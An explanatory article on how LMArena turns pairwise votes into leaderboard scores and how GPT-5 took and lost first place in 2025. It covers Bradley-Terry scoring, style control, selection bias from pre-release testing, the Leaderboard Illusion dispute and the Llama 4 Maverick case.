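# GPT-5's first place on the LMArena leaderboards in August 2025

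## How does LMArena turn votes into a ranking?

OpenAI released its language model GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and the same day it debuted in first place on LMArena's text and web development leaderboards. LMArena is a website that ranks AI models by visitors' votes. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, and picks the better answer. LMArena then uses a statistical fit to turn all the votes into one score per model.

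LMArena began as a student research project at the University of California, Berkeley. *Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) introduced it under that name in May 2023, with nine open-source models and 4,700 votes from its first week. It took the name LMArena in 2024, when it moved from the website of LMSYS, the research collective behind it, to its own site (LMSYS, *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena*, 2024). In April 2025, the LMArena team announced that it was starting a company. The site had by then evaluated more than 400 models, according to Arena (2025). The company shortened its name to Arena in January 2026, and its pages now use that name even where they describe the 2025 rules. It sells evaluations to AI developers and other businesses, and Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, put its annualized revenue from these sales at $100 million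 in June 2026.

### One battle, from prompt to vote

LMArena calls a single comparison a "battle". When a visitor enters a request, the site picks two models, sends the request to both and shows the answers side by side, as A and B. The visitor can keep chatting with the pair or vote at once that A is better, B is better, they are tied, or both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Visitors can also pick two models by name and compare them openly, but according to Arena's *FAQ* those votes don't affect the leaderboard. Some models in the anonymous battles carry codenames because their makers have not yet released them, a practice that has led to disputes over fairness.

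*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) explains that the site asks voters to choose between two answers because most people can say which they prefer, whereas thousands of strangers are unlikely to apply a grading scheme in the same way. Visitors write their own prompts. By January 2024, about 90,000 people had cast about 240,000 votes, and 77% of the conversations were in English. Conversations averaged 1.3 turns, so most voters decided after a single exchange.

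In a WebDev battle, the visitor asks for something like a simple chess game, both models write the code, and the site runs the two programs so that the visitor can try them before voting. Arena described this set-up in March 2025, three months after WebDev's launch. Every model received the same instructions and had to build its app in one file with React, a widely used toolkit for web interfaces. Apps with errors still reach the voter, according to Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)*. This helps explain why 18% of WebDev votes were "both bad", often because a program relied on a missing library or failed to compile. Ties of all kinds made up 26% of WebDev votes, compared with 35% in ordinary chat.

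The WebDev score also depends on how the site runs the models. The site required them to deliver their code in a fixed data format, and when Arena tested several models with and without this requirement, all of them scored 13 to 89 points higher without it. LMArena used this set-up until November 2025, when it moved the leaderboard to a newer coding environment, so GPT-5's August result comes from the original version.

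### From votes to scores

The models don't all meet the same opponents equally often, so simply counting wins would not rank them reliably. Chiang and colleagues steered votes towards closely matched pairs, where the order was most in doubt. Arena's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, allows extra battles for new and leading models.

Ranking models by win rate can mislead when they face different opponents. Take three invented models, Ash, Birch and Cedar. Ash wins 60 of its 100 battles against Birch, and Birch wins 810 of its 900 battles against Cedar. Ash and Cedar never meet. Birch has won 850 of its 1,000 battles, or 85%, and Ash has won only 60%, so a table of win rates puts Birch first even though Ash won most of the battles between them. Birch has the higher win rate because it fought 900 of its battles against a weak opponent.

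LMArena corrects for this with the Bradley-Terry model, a method from 1952 for ranking competitors by paired comparisons. Each competitor gets one score, and the gap between two scores fixes the chance that one beats the other:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(\text{score}_B - \text{score}_A)/400}}$$

Two models with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 20 points raises the leader's chance to 53%, a lead of 100 points to 64%, and a lead of 400 points to 91%.

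A computer searches for the set of scores that makes the recorded votes most probable. In the invented example, Ash's 60% win rate against Birch corresponds to a gap of 70 points, and Birch's 90% win rate against Cedar corresponds to a gap of 382 points. If Cedar's score is 1,000, Birch gets 1,382 and Ash gets 1,452, which puts Ash first. Ash and Cedar never met, but based on these scores, Ash would be expected to beat Cedar 93% of the time.

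The starting point of 1,000 is arbitrary. Adding 500 to all three scores wouldn't change any predicted win rate, so only differences between scores have meaning. Arena multiplies its raw scores by 400 and adds 1,000, a scaling it describes as cosmetic, to put them in the familiar range of chess ratings.

Real votes rarely fit a single set of scores exactly. If Ash did meet Cedar and won only 80% of the time, no three scores could reproduce all the results, and the fitted scores would be a compromise. One score per model also can't represent a rock-paper-scissors pattern, in which each of three models tends to beat the next. Chiang and colleagues therefore calculated the scores' uncertainty with a method that remains valid even when the formula is only an approximation.

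LMArena counts a tie as half a win and half a loss, a rule that goes back to LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023). Its WebDev analysis also treats "both bad" votes as ties, so two excellent answers can affect the ranking in the same way as two useless ones.

The site first used Elo, the chess rating system, which updates ratings after every game and gives recent games more weight. That suits players who improve or decline. LMSYS switched to the Bradley-Terry model in December 2023, reasoning that most language models stay the same and that it had the full record of battles, so their order need not matter. The assumption that models stay the same is less safe for those that companies host themselves and can change without notice. When LMSYS separated two dated versions of GPT-4 that it had lumped together, they scored 1201 and 1152, though a change in the voters or opponents might have caused part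 of that gap.

### Style control

Voters like long answers with tidy formatting, and a model can gain votes that way without being any more correct or useful. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced a correction. Alongside the scores of the two models, the fit now includes terms for how their answers differ in length and in the number of headers, lists and bold passages:

$$\text{log-odds that A wins} = (\text{strength}_A - \text{strength}_B) + \gamma_1 d_{\text{length}} + \gamma_2 d_{\text{headers}} + \gamma_3 d_{\text{lists}} + \gamma_4 d_{\text{bold}}$$

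Each *d* is the difference between the two answers divided by their total, put on a common scale. An extra 20 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) therefore matters little between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but a lot between answers of 20 and 40. The fit estimates the γ values and the strengths together from the votes. The length term then captures any advantage that generally goes with length, leaving the rest in the model's own score.

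Length mattered far more than formatting. Its coefficient was 0.249, while the largest formatting coefficient, for lists, was 0.031. After the correction, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The leader at the time, a ChatGPT version of GPT-4o, stayed first. In April 2025, Chen, Chiang and colleagues extended the method to emoji and emotional tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*

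Style control can overcorrect. A model that works through a problem step by step writes more and may also be right more often, and the fit cannot fully separate the effect of length from the effect of better reasoning. LMSYS acknowledged this and hoped to run randomized trials. Style control seems to have been the default for ordinary chat by August 2025, since an entry of 26 August in Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* lists the new search leaderboard as an exception, because style appeared to work differently there.

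### Intervals and shared ranks

A score from a limited number of votes is an estimate, so LMArena publishes it with a confidence interval, a range that should contain the true score in about 95% of cases. More votes make the range narrower. In August 2025, a model's rank was one plus the number of models whose whole interval lay above its own, so models with overlapping intervals could share a place.

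LMArena released its ranking code as *Arena-Rank*, with sample ratings from a batch of public votes. These ratings come from a plain Bradley-Terry fit without style control, so they differ from the scores on the site. The last column below shows the top seven models' ranks under the shared-rank rule.

| Model | Score | 95% interval | Shared rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemini-2.5-pro | 1124.1 | 1117.6 to 1130.5 | 1 |
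| gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25 | 1097.9 | 1082.0 to 1113.8 | 2 |
| grok-4-0709 | 1093.3 | 1078.4 to 1108.3 | 2 |
| o3-2025-04-16 | 1079.4 | 1072.9 to 1085.9 | 2 |
| chatgpt-4o-latest-20250326 | 1078.1 | 1071.3 to 1084.9 | 2 |
| gemini-2.5-pro-preview-05-06 | 1074.8 | 1064.6 to 1085.1 | 2 |
| deepseek-r1-0528 | 1074.5 | 1067.2 to 1081.8 | 3 |

Five models share second place although their scores span 23 points. The scores in the last two rows differ by only 0.3 points, yet the Gemini preview ranks second and DeepSeek's model third. The Gemini preview has the wider interval, which reaches high enough to overlap with the intervals of all the models above it except the leader. Under this rule, a model can rank better because its score is less certain, which matters for a new model with few votes. Chiang and colleagues designed the rule to make it unlikely that a model would rank lower than it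 deserved, but it doesn't offer the same protection against ranks that are too high.

A model therefore ranked first in August 2025 if no rival's interval lay entirely above its own, so several models could share first place. LMArena later dropped shared ranks. Arena now gives each model a separate rank by score and a "rank spread", which runs from the best to the worst place that the intervals allow. On LMArena's *WebDev Leaderboard* of 16 December 2025, the models ranked second to fifth scored between 1465 and 1485, and each had a rank spread from second to fifth.

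### The rules of July 2025

LMArena had revised its calculations on 23 July 2025, two weeks before GPT-5's release. The main change concerned models with few battles, either because they were new or because the site had retired them. According to Arena, the fit now weights each battle in inverse proportion to how often battles of its kind occur. In the invented example, Birch and Cedar supplied 900 of the 1,000 votes. The weights are meant to keep that one pairing from dominating the fit if the three models' results conflict.

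When a few votes carry a large weight, chance has more influence on the score, so the intervals became wider and ties more common. The same update also changed how the site calculates the intervals. It used to draw many random samples from its votes and recalculate the scores for each, but now it uses a direct formula. The two methods gave nearly the same intervals in the company's comparison, so the extra width comes from the weights.

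Nine days earlier LMArena had tightened its filters. One of them limits how many votes count from the most frequent 0.5% of prompts, which removes about 10% of all votes. Repeated prompts had already been common on WebDev, where many visitors clicked on the sample prompts on the start page. When LMArena removed the duplicates there, the number of votes fell from 103,096 to 61,473, but the ranking hardly changed.

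The second filter is meant to exclude votes from people who know which models they are comparing. A visitor might find out by asking the models for their names. The site had long used keywords to catch conversations that mentioned model or company names, and in July 2025 it strengthened this check with a language model that looks for prompts that try to expose a model's identity. The site discards the votes from those conversations, which make up less than 4% of the total. It did not add a filter for people with statistically abnormal voting patterns until 17 September, after GPT-5's debut.

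### What the score measures

An Arena score measures the preferences of people who chose to visit the site and wrote their own prompts. Chiang and colleagues expected most users to be hobbyists and researchers who enjoy trying new models, and warned that their prompts might differ from those in professional or specialist use.

The mix of prompts affects the ranking because the gap between two models can be large on one subject and small on another. In a small test with 30 prompts per topic and another AI model as the judge, Chiang and colleagues found that GPT-4 beat the weaker Llama-2-70b-chat 97% of the time on game programming in Python, but only 53% of the time on film recommendations. With more programmers among the voters, the two models would have ranked further apart.

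Nobody checks the answers before a vote counts. Chiang and colleagues had graduate students at Berkeley re-judge 160 battles between GPT-4-Turbo and weaker models, with the models' names hidden and a search engine at hand. The students spent three to five minutes on each battle. Their verdicts matched the original votes in 73% to 83% of cases, while two students agreed with each other in 79% to 90%. Chiang and colleagues attributed most of the difference to visitors who made mistakes or missed factual errors. GPT-4-Turbo won 81% of its battles against Llama-2-13b by the visitors' votes and 87% to 89% by the students', so the stronger model got less credit from people who did not look things up.

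Chiang and colleagues acknowledged that the original design did not assess safety. It also left out everything that takes time to show, since a visitor who votes after one exchange cannot yet know whether the advice worked or whether the model's manner will become annoying after a month of daily use.

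## What did GPT-5 score, and how long did it lead?

On 7 August 2025, LMArena announced that GPT-5 was first on its leaderboards for text, WebDev and vision (prompts that include images). GPT-5 also came first in several categories of text prompts, including hard prompts, coding, math, creativity and long queries. LMArena credited it with the highest Arena score to date. The site had tested the model before its release under the codename "summit". *GPT-5s Are Alive* (Mowshowitz, 2025) reproduces the announcement.

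That record adds little to the first-place ranking, because LMArena had changed how it calculated scores two weeks earlier and GPT-5's score wasn't directly comparable with those of earlier leaders on older leaderboards.

### The margins on launch day

GPT-5's lead on the text leaderboard was small. Wildeford, in *GPT-5*, described it as a slight edge over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had long dominated the board. Mowshowitz thought GPT-5 was clearly first, but "not by a stunning margin". Arena later released a public dataset of its full leaderboard history, which includes the exact launch-day score.

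GPT-5's lead was much larger on WebDev, at 75 points over Gemini 2.5 Pro and 100 points over Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, these leads correspond to expected win rates of about 61% against Gemini and 64% against Claude, counting a tie as half a win. If 26% of battles end in ties, as in LMArena's earlier WebDev data, a 61% win rate means about 48 wins, 26 ties and 26 losses in 100 battles.

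Wildeford gave little weight to the text result. He thought the leading models had all become too good for the prompts that typical visitors write, and that voters could no longer tell a good model from a great one. This might explain why the text scores were so close. It fits the WebDev result less well, since voters there did separate the same models, perhaps because a broken program is easier to notice than a weak paragraph.

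The model in this debut was gpt-5-high, the reasoning model at its highest setting. Arena's changelog first lists it only as "GPT-5". The later text board had four GPT-5 entries, but LMArena added three of them (gpt-5-chat, gpt-5-mini-high and gpt-5-nano-high) on 15 August as "additional" models, which leaves only gpt-5-high for the debut. The WebDev board later listed its entry as "GPT-5 (high)".

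### From August to October

On launch day, Goldman (2025) asked in *Will GPT-5 let OpenAI break away from the pack?* whether GPT-5 could make OpenAI the undisputed leader again, and for how long. Within days, on 11 August, LMArena added a new competitor, Claude Opus 4.1, to its text and WebDev boards. It added the model's "thinking" version, which reasons at length before it answers, on 18 August. Anthropic dates the release of Opus 4.1 to 5 August, so the Claude model in LMArena's launch comparison was already out of date when GPT-5 appeared.

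GPT-5 still led both boards in the week after its release, according to Android Central's *GPT-5 vs. Gemini 2.5 Pro*. By 17 October it had lost the text lead. On that day's version of LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview*, the top of the text board looked like this:

| Model | Score | Votes | Shared rank | Joined the text board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1451 | 54,137 | 1 | before GPT-5 |
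| Claude Opus 4.1 (thinking) | 1446 | 21,340 | 1 | 18 August |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (thinking) | 1445 | 6,312 | 1 | 3 October |
| GPT-4.5 | 1441 | 14,644 | 1 | before GPT-5 |
| ChatGPT-4o (March 2025) | 1440 | 40,052 | 2 | before GPT-5 |
| o3 | 1439 | 51,331 | 2 | before GPT-5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1438 | 6,174 | 2 | 2 October |
| gpt-5-high | 1437 | 23,629 | 2 | 7 August |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1437 | 33,354 | 2 | 11 August |

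Seven models scored higher than gpt-5-high, but it shared second place because only one of them had a confidence interval entirely above its own. That model was almost certainly Gemini, which had the highest score and the most votes. Gemini's 14-point lead means voters would prefer it to gpt-5-high about 52% of the time.

In August, GPT-5 led at least five text categories. In October, it shared first place in one of the seven categories on the overview page and ranked from 5th to 16th in the other six. On the vision board, gpt-5-high was not in the top ten.

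On the WebDev leaderboard, GPT-5 still had the highest score, 1476 from 5,491 votes, but it now shared first place with a newer Claude, Opus 4.1, whose thinking version scored 1472 and standard version 1460. GPT-5 had kept nearly all of its lead over the models it beat in August. It was 74 points ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 75 at launch, and 92 points ahead of Claude Opus 4, compared with 100.

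GPT-5 therefore lost the text lead sometime between mid-August and mid-October, but it was still tied for first in WebDev ten weeks after its debut.

### Why did the text lead disappear?

New rivals account for only part of the fall. Three of the seven models above gpt-5-high in October had joined the board after it. The other four were already there on 7 August, when GPT-5 scored higher than all of them. A newcomer can affect the gap between two older models, because LMArena fits one set of scores to all the battles. For instance, if GPT-5 lost unusually often to Claude Opus 4.1, its score would also drop relative to Gemini's, though nobody has shown that this happened.

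New votes are a more direct explanation. The launch score rested on early votes, including those for "summit", and by October gpt-5-high had 23,629. LMArena acknowledged the general problem on 18 September, when it began to mark the scores of newly released models as preliminary if it had tested them anonymously, because scores may shift as prompts and votes change after launch. Chance could also have played a part, because when several models are so close together, the one that ranks first has probably had some luck in its early battles.

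The visitors may have changed as well. On 26 August LMArena added a Google image model nicknamed "nano-banana", which drew so many people to the site that image requests turned up in battles between models that couldn't produce images. LMArena removed these requests from the vision results on 2 September and from the text results on 8 September. By October, the model had 8.7 million votes on the image-editing board. An Arena score depends on who votes, and the voters in September were probably different from those in early August, though it is conjecture that the newcomers also had different tastes in text answers.

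LMArena also recalculated the scores after two other filter changes: the September filter against abnormal voting patterns, and one on 4 October that removed the rare battles in which a model had met itself. Arena's changelog gives the dates of these changes but not their effect on GPT-5. Neither seems likely to explain the fall. Votes that ignore answer quality pull the win rates between models towards 50%, so removing them should widen the gaps between models rather than reverse their order.

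Arena's text leaderboard of 18 November 2026 has an entry that matches gpt-5-high by maker, price and position, with a score of 1435 (±5) from 31,648 votes. The score therefore hardly changed in the thirteen months after October 2025, so the drop happened in the first ten weeks. This is some evidence that the drop came from the early votes or the early voters rather than from a gradual decline, but it doesn't show which of the two was responsible.

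### The prediction market that went to Google

GPT-5's first place in text also depended on style control. With style control off, it did not lead LMArena's text board even at launch. Mowshowitz discussed a prediction market where people bet on which company would have the best AI model at the end of August. Its rules used the board with style control off and gave Google the win in a tie, and the market resolved in Google's favor.

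Mowshowitz concluded that GPT-5 had fallen short of expectations, since bettors had expected it to lead despite these rules. The result doesn't show that GPT-5 had lost first place on the default board by the end of August. Both versions of the board use the same votes and differ only in whether they correct for length and formatting. That correction evidently helped GPT-5 against Gemini, as it would if GPT-5's answers were shorter or more plainly formatted. Anyone who thinks voters are right to prefer long, neatly formatted answers could fairly have ranked Gemini first on 7 August.

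### Other tests at launch

GPT-5 also ranks at or near the top in tests that don't rely on visitors' votes, usually by a small margin. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a capabilities index. GPT-5 scores 150 on it and ranked first of 136 models at its release, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5*. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, scores 147, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 145.

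Results on individual tests were more mixed. GPT-5 solved 10% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, in which a model must infer an abstract rule from a few examples, compared with 16% for Grok 4 and 5% for Gemini. On the older and easier ARC-AGI-1, GPT-5 scored 66% and Grok 4 scored 67%. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level math problems, GPT-5 scored 22% and Gemini scored 0%.

On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real faults in existing software, GPT-5's standing against Claude Opus 4.1 depended on who ran the test. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* reported that OpenAI's own evaluation put GPT-5 just ahead, by 74.9% to 74.5%. When Epoch AI ran the test, Claude got 63% and GPT-5 got 59%, according to Mowshowitz. Epoch had used GPT-5's medium reasoning setting, and Mowshowitz estimated that the high setting would reach about 61%, still behind Claude.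 Epoch's result is slightly at odds with GPT-5's WebDev win, but the tasks are quite different. WebDev visitors judge a small new app by trying it out, and no existing code has to keep working.

The evaluation group METR found that GPT-5 succeeded half the time on software tasks that take people 2 hours and 17 minutes. This was a record, though Wildeford had predicted 2 hours and 54 minutes from the existing trend and considered the two figures consistent given the uncertainty. According to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT-5 beats Gemini and Grok in tests*, versions of GPT-5 took the first three places on LiveBench, a benchmark of questions with checkable answers. On SimpleBench, a test of everyday reasoning and trick questions, GPT-5 came fifth, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.

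GPT-5 led the Epoch index for about two months. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro took first place when it came out on 7 October, with a score of 151, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5 Pro*. Short leads had become normal by then. Epoch AI calculated that GPT-4 led for about a year after its release in 2023, but the next longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months.

### The boards of 2026

Arena's text leaderboard of 22 November 2026 ranks 427 models (Arena, 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is first with a score of 1527, and no OpenAI model is in the top fifteen. GPT-5 (High) is 113th. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which GPT-5 displaced in August 2025, is ahead of it at 95th. Epoch AI's index ranks these two in the opposite order, with GPT-5 71st and Gemini 2.5 Pro 95th of 242 models.

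WebDev scores from 2026 can't be compared with GPT-5's 1476 because they come from the newer coding environment. LMArena kept the old results on a separate "legacy" board. On the WebDev board of 19 June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led 90 models with a score of 1654, according to Arena.

Gemini 4 Carbon, the newer model, leads GPT-5 by about 92 points in text, which corresponds to an expected win rate of 63%. That gap is smaller than you might expect from their ranks. On the day GPT-5 came out, its lead over Claude Opus 4 in WebDev was slightly larger than 92 points.

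## Did anonymous testing before release inflate the result?

GPT-5 could enter the leaderboards on its release day because visitors had already voted on it under the codename "summit". LMArena's critics argue that such tests let a company try many versions of a model and publish only the luckiest score. Such luck could explain GPT-5's narrow lead in text, but not its 75-point lead in WebDev.

### How pre-release testing works

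Under LMSYS's public policy (LMSYS, 2024), a company gives the site access to an unreleased model, and the site enters it in battles under a codename. The test runs until the model has enough votes for a stable score or the company withdraws it. LMSYS then shares the score privately with the company, along with up to 20% of the votes, and removes the model from the battles. The leaderboard lists only models that the public can use, so the score of a model that is never released stays private.

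Companies can't choose whether to publish the score of a model that is already public. Arena says that under its current rules, nobody can stop a test of a public model once it has begun, and that the score goes on the leaderboard whatever it is.

Votes from an anonymous test could also count towards the public score. Before the rules changed in 2025, the site listed a tested model once it had received 2,000 votes since testing began, according to LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. LMArena counted more than 300 anonymous tests in *Celebrating Community Impact*, compared with just over 400 public models.

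### Why the best of several scores is too high

Suppose a company tests ten equally good variants of a model. Each variant's score has a 95% interval of about 10 points either way, so some will score above their true level and others below it by chance. If the company releases the variant with the highest score, that score will be about 8 points too high on average, an effect called selection bias.

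The table shows the average bonus for other numbers of equally good variants, with the same interval.

| Variants tested | Average bonus for the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 3 | 4 points |
| 5 | 6 points |
| 10 | 8 points |
| 27 | 10 points |
| 50 | 11 points |

The bonus grows slowly as the company adds variants, and it halves if each variant gets four times as many votes. It also fades as votes come in after the release, because the luck in the test votes doesn't carry over to new ones. If 3,000 test votes put a model 11 points too high and it then collects 9,000 new votes, the combined score will be about 3 points too high.

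If the variants really differ, new votes don't remove the advantage, because the company has found a version that voters prefer. Whether this is a problem depends on how well those voters' preferences reflect the qualities that a reader of the leaderboard cares about.

### The charges against LMArena

*The Leaderboard Illusion*, a paper that Singh, Nan and colleagues released in April 2025, argued that LMArena's practices favored a handful of large companies. Its data covered 2 million battles and 243 models from 42 developers. The paper later appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

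Several of the authors work at Cohere, which submits its own models to LMArena. They disclosed this and explained that they started the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in few battles. Working at Cohere gave them a commercial interest in the outcome, but also data that outsiders lacked.

LMArena's public datasets leave out private tests, so Singh and colleagues had to look for them on the site. Between January and March 2025 they collected 5,864 battles, in which they asked the anonymous models to identify themselves. If a model consistently answered that Meta had trained it, they counted it as Meta's. They found 27 Meta variants in the main arena shortly before the release of Llama 4, and another 16 on the vision leaderboard. They also found ten private models from Google, seven from Amazon and three from OpenAI, but none from academic labs. They could not match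 14 models to any company, and some of their attributions may be wrong, since models can misreport their origin.

LMArena replied that any developer can test as many variants as it likes if the site has capacity, and that large labs test more because they build more. It also denied having an "unstated policy", since it had published its testing rules in March 2024. Those rules described anonymous tests but did not mention testing many variants at once, so a small lab could have read them without learning that this was possible. LMArena promised to state this explicitly, and its current policy does.

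### How large is the bias?

Singh and colleagues tested the effect on LMArena. They submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small Cohere model, without saying that they were the same. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them. They then submitted two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between.

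LMArena objected that the gap between the identical copies was ordinary noise, since their confidence intervals overlapped. That is true, but a company that can choose which of two noisy scores to publish will still tend to publish one that is too high. The second pair's intervals overlap too, so the experiment can't show how much of the 38-point gap was a real difference between the versions.

The paper also contains a simulation of a company testing more variants, but reports its results inconsistently. The gain is about 100 points from ten variants in the summary and about 50 points from 20 in the main text. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena objected that the size of the gain depended entirely on how much the simulated variants were assumed to differ. It also argued that the simulation mixed up luck with real differences in quality, and that helping developers find their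 best model is part of a benchmark's job.

LMArena ran a simulation with identical submissions, starting from real votes. It found a bonus of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrank towards zero as new votes came in. This estimate is credible because, with 3,000 votes and about a third of battles ending in ties, a model's interval is roughly 10 points either way. The table above also gives 11 points for 50 variants. LMArena therefore has the stronger case about how much luck adds to a score. But 11 points still matters on a leaderboard where the top four text models are within 10 points of each other, as they were in October 2025.

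### Who gets the data?

Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data from LMArena's battles and Google 19.2%. This was partly because their models appeared often. A single model from OpenAI or Google took part in up to 34% of battles on its busiest day, compared with at most 3.3% for one from the startup Reka. Companies that run their own models also see every prompt the site sends them, while developers whose models run on someone else's servers may have to ask LMArena for a 20% sample.

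LMArena confirmed that it shows the best models more often, to give visitors a better experience. It disputed the paper's figure for open models, saying it left out models with downloadable weights, such as Llama, and put the share of all open models at 40.9%. The figures in the current version of the paper add up to 38.6%, which is close to LMArena's number. Neither side disputes that a large share goes to two companies.

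To test whether the data are useful, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small Cohere model, with LMArena data as 0%, 30% or 70% of the training mix. They tested them on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, with another AI model as the judge. The win rate against Meta's Llama 3.1 8B was 23.5% without LMArena data, 42.7% with the 30% mix and 49.9% with the 70% mix. Scores on MMLU, a general test of knowledge, fell slightly, so the gain seems to have been specific to prompts like LMArena's.

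LMArena replied that ArenaHard has no human voters, so the experiment can't show how much a model would gain on the real leaderboard. This is a fair objection to the paper's headline figure of a 112% improvement, but it doesn't rule out a smaller gain with human voters, especially since 7.3% of visitors' prompts from December 2024 were repeated word for word in January. According to The Decoder, LMArena also thinks it is good if testing and data help developers satisfy the preferences of millions of people, which would make training on the data a legitimate way to improve a model.

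Finally, Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although LMArena's code listed only 47 as retired. Retiring models can distort the ranking, because visitors' prompts change over time and a retired model keeps a score based on older prompts. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, removing one model halfway through changed the final order. LMArena promised to mark retired models clearly, and it now keeps a public list.

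### The Llama 4 Maverick case

The model ranked on LMArena may not be the one people can download. In April 2025, a version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had submitted as "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" ranked second behind Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. When LMArena added the version that Meta had released, it came 32nd, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

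LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental Llama 4 model's battles. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that its answers were longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the model to appeal to human voters. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* pointed out that the rules had not specifically forbidden such customization, and the model's name included the word "experimental".

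A fall from second to 32nd is far too large for lucky votes to explain. Meta had tuned the model for conversation, and voters evidently liked the result. LMArena tightened its rules afterwards. A company that offers a model on the site before its general release must now confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical, and LMArena removes the model if they differ.

### How few votes can change first place?

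First place can also depend on a few individual votes. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, looked for the votes with the most influence on the gap between two models, removed them and recalculated the scores. In an older set of 57,477 votes, removing two swapped the top two models, both versions of GPT-4. In each of those votes, the second-placed version had lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd or 45th.

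This is a worst case, since Huang and colleagues deliberately picked the most damaging votes. Removing two votes at random would almost never have this effect. The result mainly shows that the two models were practically tied. Removing 17 of 109,892 NBA games also changes the top team. On WebDev, changing the top model required removing 18 of 10,501 votes. Rankings were generally harder to overturn when the gap between the models was larger.

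Someone who wanted to cheat would need more votes than that, but perhaps not many more. Huang and colleagues cite research in which a few hundred rigged votes, out of 1.7 million, significantly changed the top of the ranking. Singh and colleagues worried that pre-release testing makes rigging easier, because LMArena tells companies when a test begins and which codename their model has. There is no public evidence that anyone rigged votes for GPT-5.

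### Who pays LMArena?

In 2024 the project was funded only by gifts of money, cloud computing and API credits (free use of companies' models), which LMSYS said came without conditions. By the time GPT-5 came out, LMArena was a company with investors. Its first funding round, in May 2025, valued it at $600 million, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). A second round in January 2026, led by Felicis and the University of California's investment arm, raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion. Cooley's *LMArena Secures $150 Million Series A* (2026) lists Andreessen Horowitz and Kleiner Perkins among the other investors.

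LMArena began selling evaluations in September 2025, the month after GPT-5's debut, and its annualized revenue reached $30 million in less than four months, according to Bridge Middle East. Roof and Drew named OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft as customers in *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*. LMArena therefore earns money from companies whose models it ranks. That gives it a reason to keep them happy, but also to protect its reputation for neutrality, without which its evaluations would be worth little. The customers also compete with each other, so favoring OpenAI would have meant offending Google. No public evidence shows that OpenAI paid for the tests of GPT-5 or that money affected its score.

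### What this means for GPT-5

OpenAI and LMArena have not published a full list of the variants that OpenAI tested that summer, so the size of any selection bias is uncertain. Singh and colleagues found three OpenAI variants tested earlier in the year. In its reply, LMArena described Cohere's nine tests as two to three times as many as labs like OpenAI had run, which implies roughly three to five. If OpenAI tested a similar number before GPT-5, the bonus would be about 4 to 6 points, according to the table. OpenAI may well have tested more for such an important release, but even 50 variants would give only about 11 points with 3,000 votes each.

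GPT-5 led Gemini 2.5 Pro only slightly in text, so a few points could have decided first place. Gemini had been on the public leaderboard for months, and new votes had probably corrected any early luck in its score, while GPT-5's score on launch day still relied on early votes. GPT-5's later fall in text is consistent with selection having inflated its score. But it lost more than 14 points relative to Gemini, which is more than LMArena's estimate of the bias, so selection was probably not the only cause.

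When GPT-5 debuted, the leaderboard carried no warning that its score might drop. In its reply to Singh and colleagues, LMArena had promised to mark a model's score as "provisional" until it had 2,000 new votes, but only if more than ten models had been tested in parallel. LMArena introduced the label, now called "preliminary", on 18 September 2025, six weeks after GPT-5's debut. It applies regardless of how many variants a company tested.

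GPT-5's WebDev lead is much too large to be explained by OpenAI picking the luckiest of many tested variants. Even if OpenAI had tested 50 equally good variants there with only 1,000 votes each, the best score would have been about 21 points too high on average, and GPT-5 led by 75. A lead due to luck should have faded by October, but GPT-5's had barely shrunk. OpenAI may still have chosen or trained a model that suited WebDev's visitors especially well, which more votes from the same visitors would not reveal.

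## Why did many ChatGPT users dislike a model that voters ranked first?

When OpenAI put GPT-5 into ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, it removed eight older models, including GPT-4o, the previous default. Willison (2025) pointed out in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that there was no transition period. Old conversations reopened in the nearest GPT-5 equivalent. Within a day, ChatGPT's forum on Reddit was full of complaints and OpenAI had begun to reverse the decision.

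### From launch to retreat

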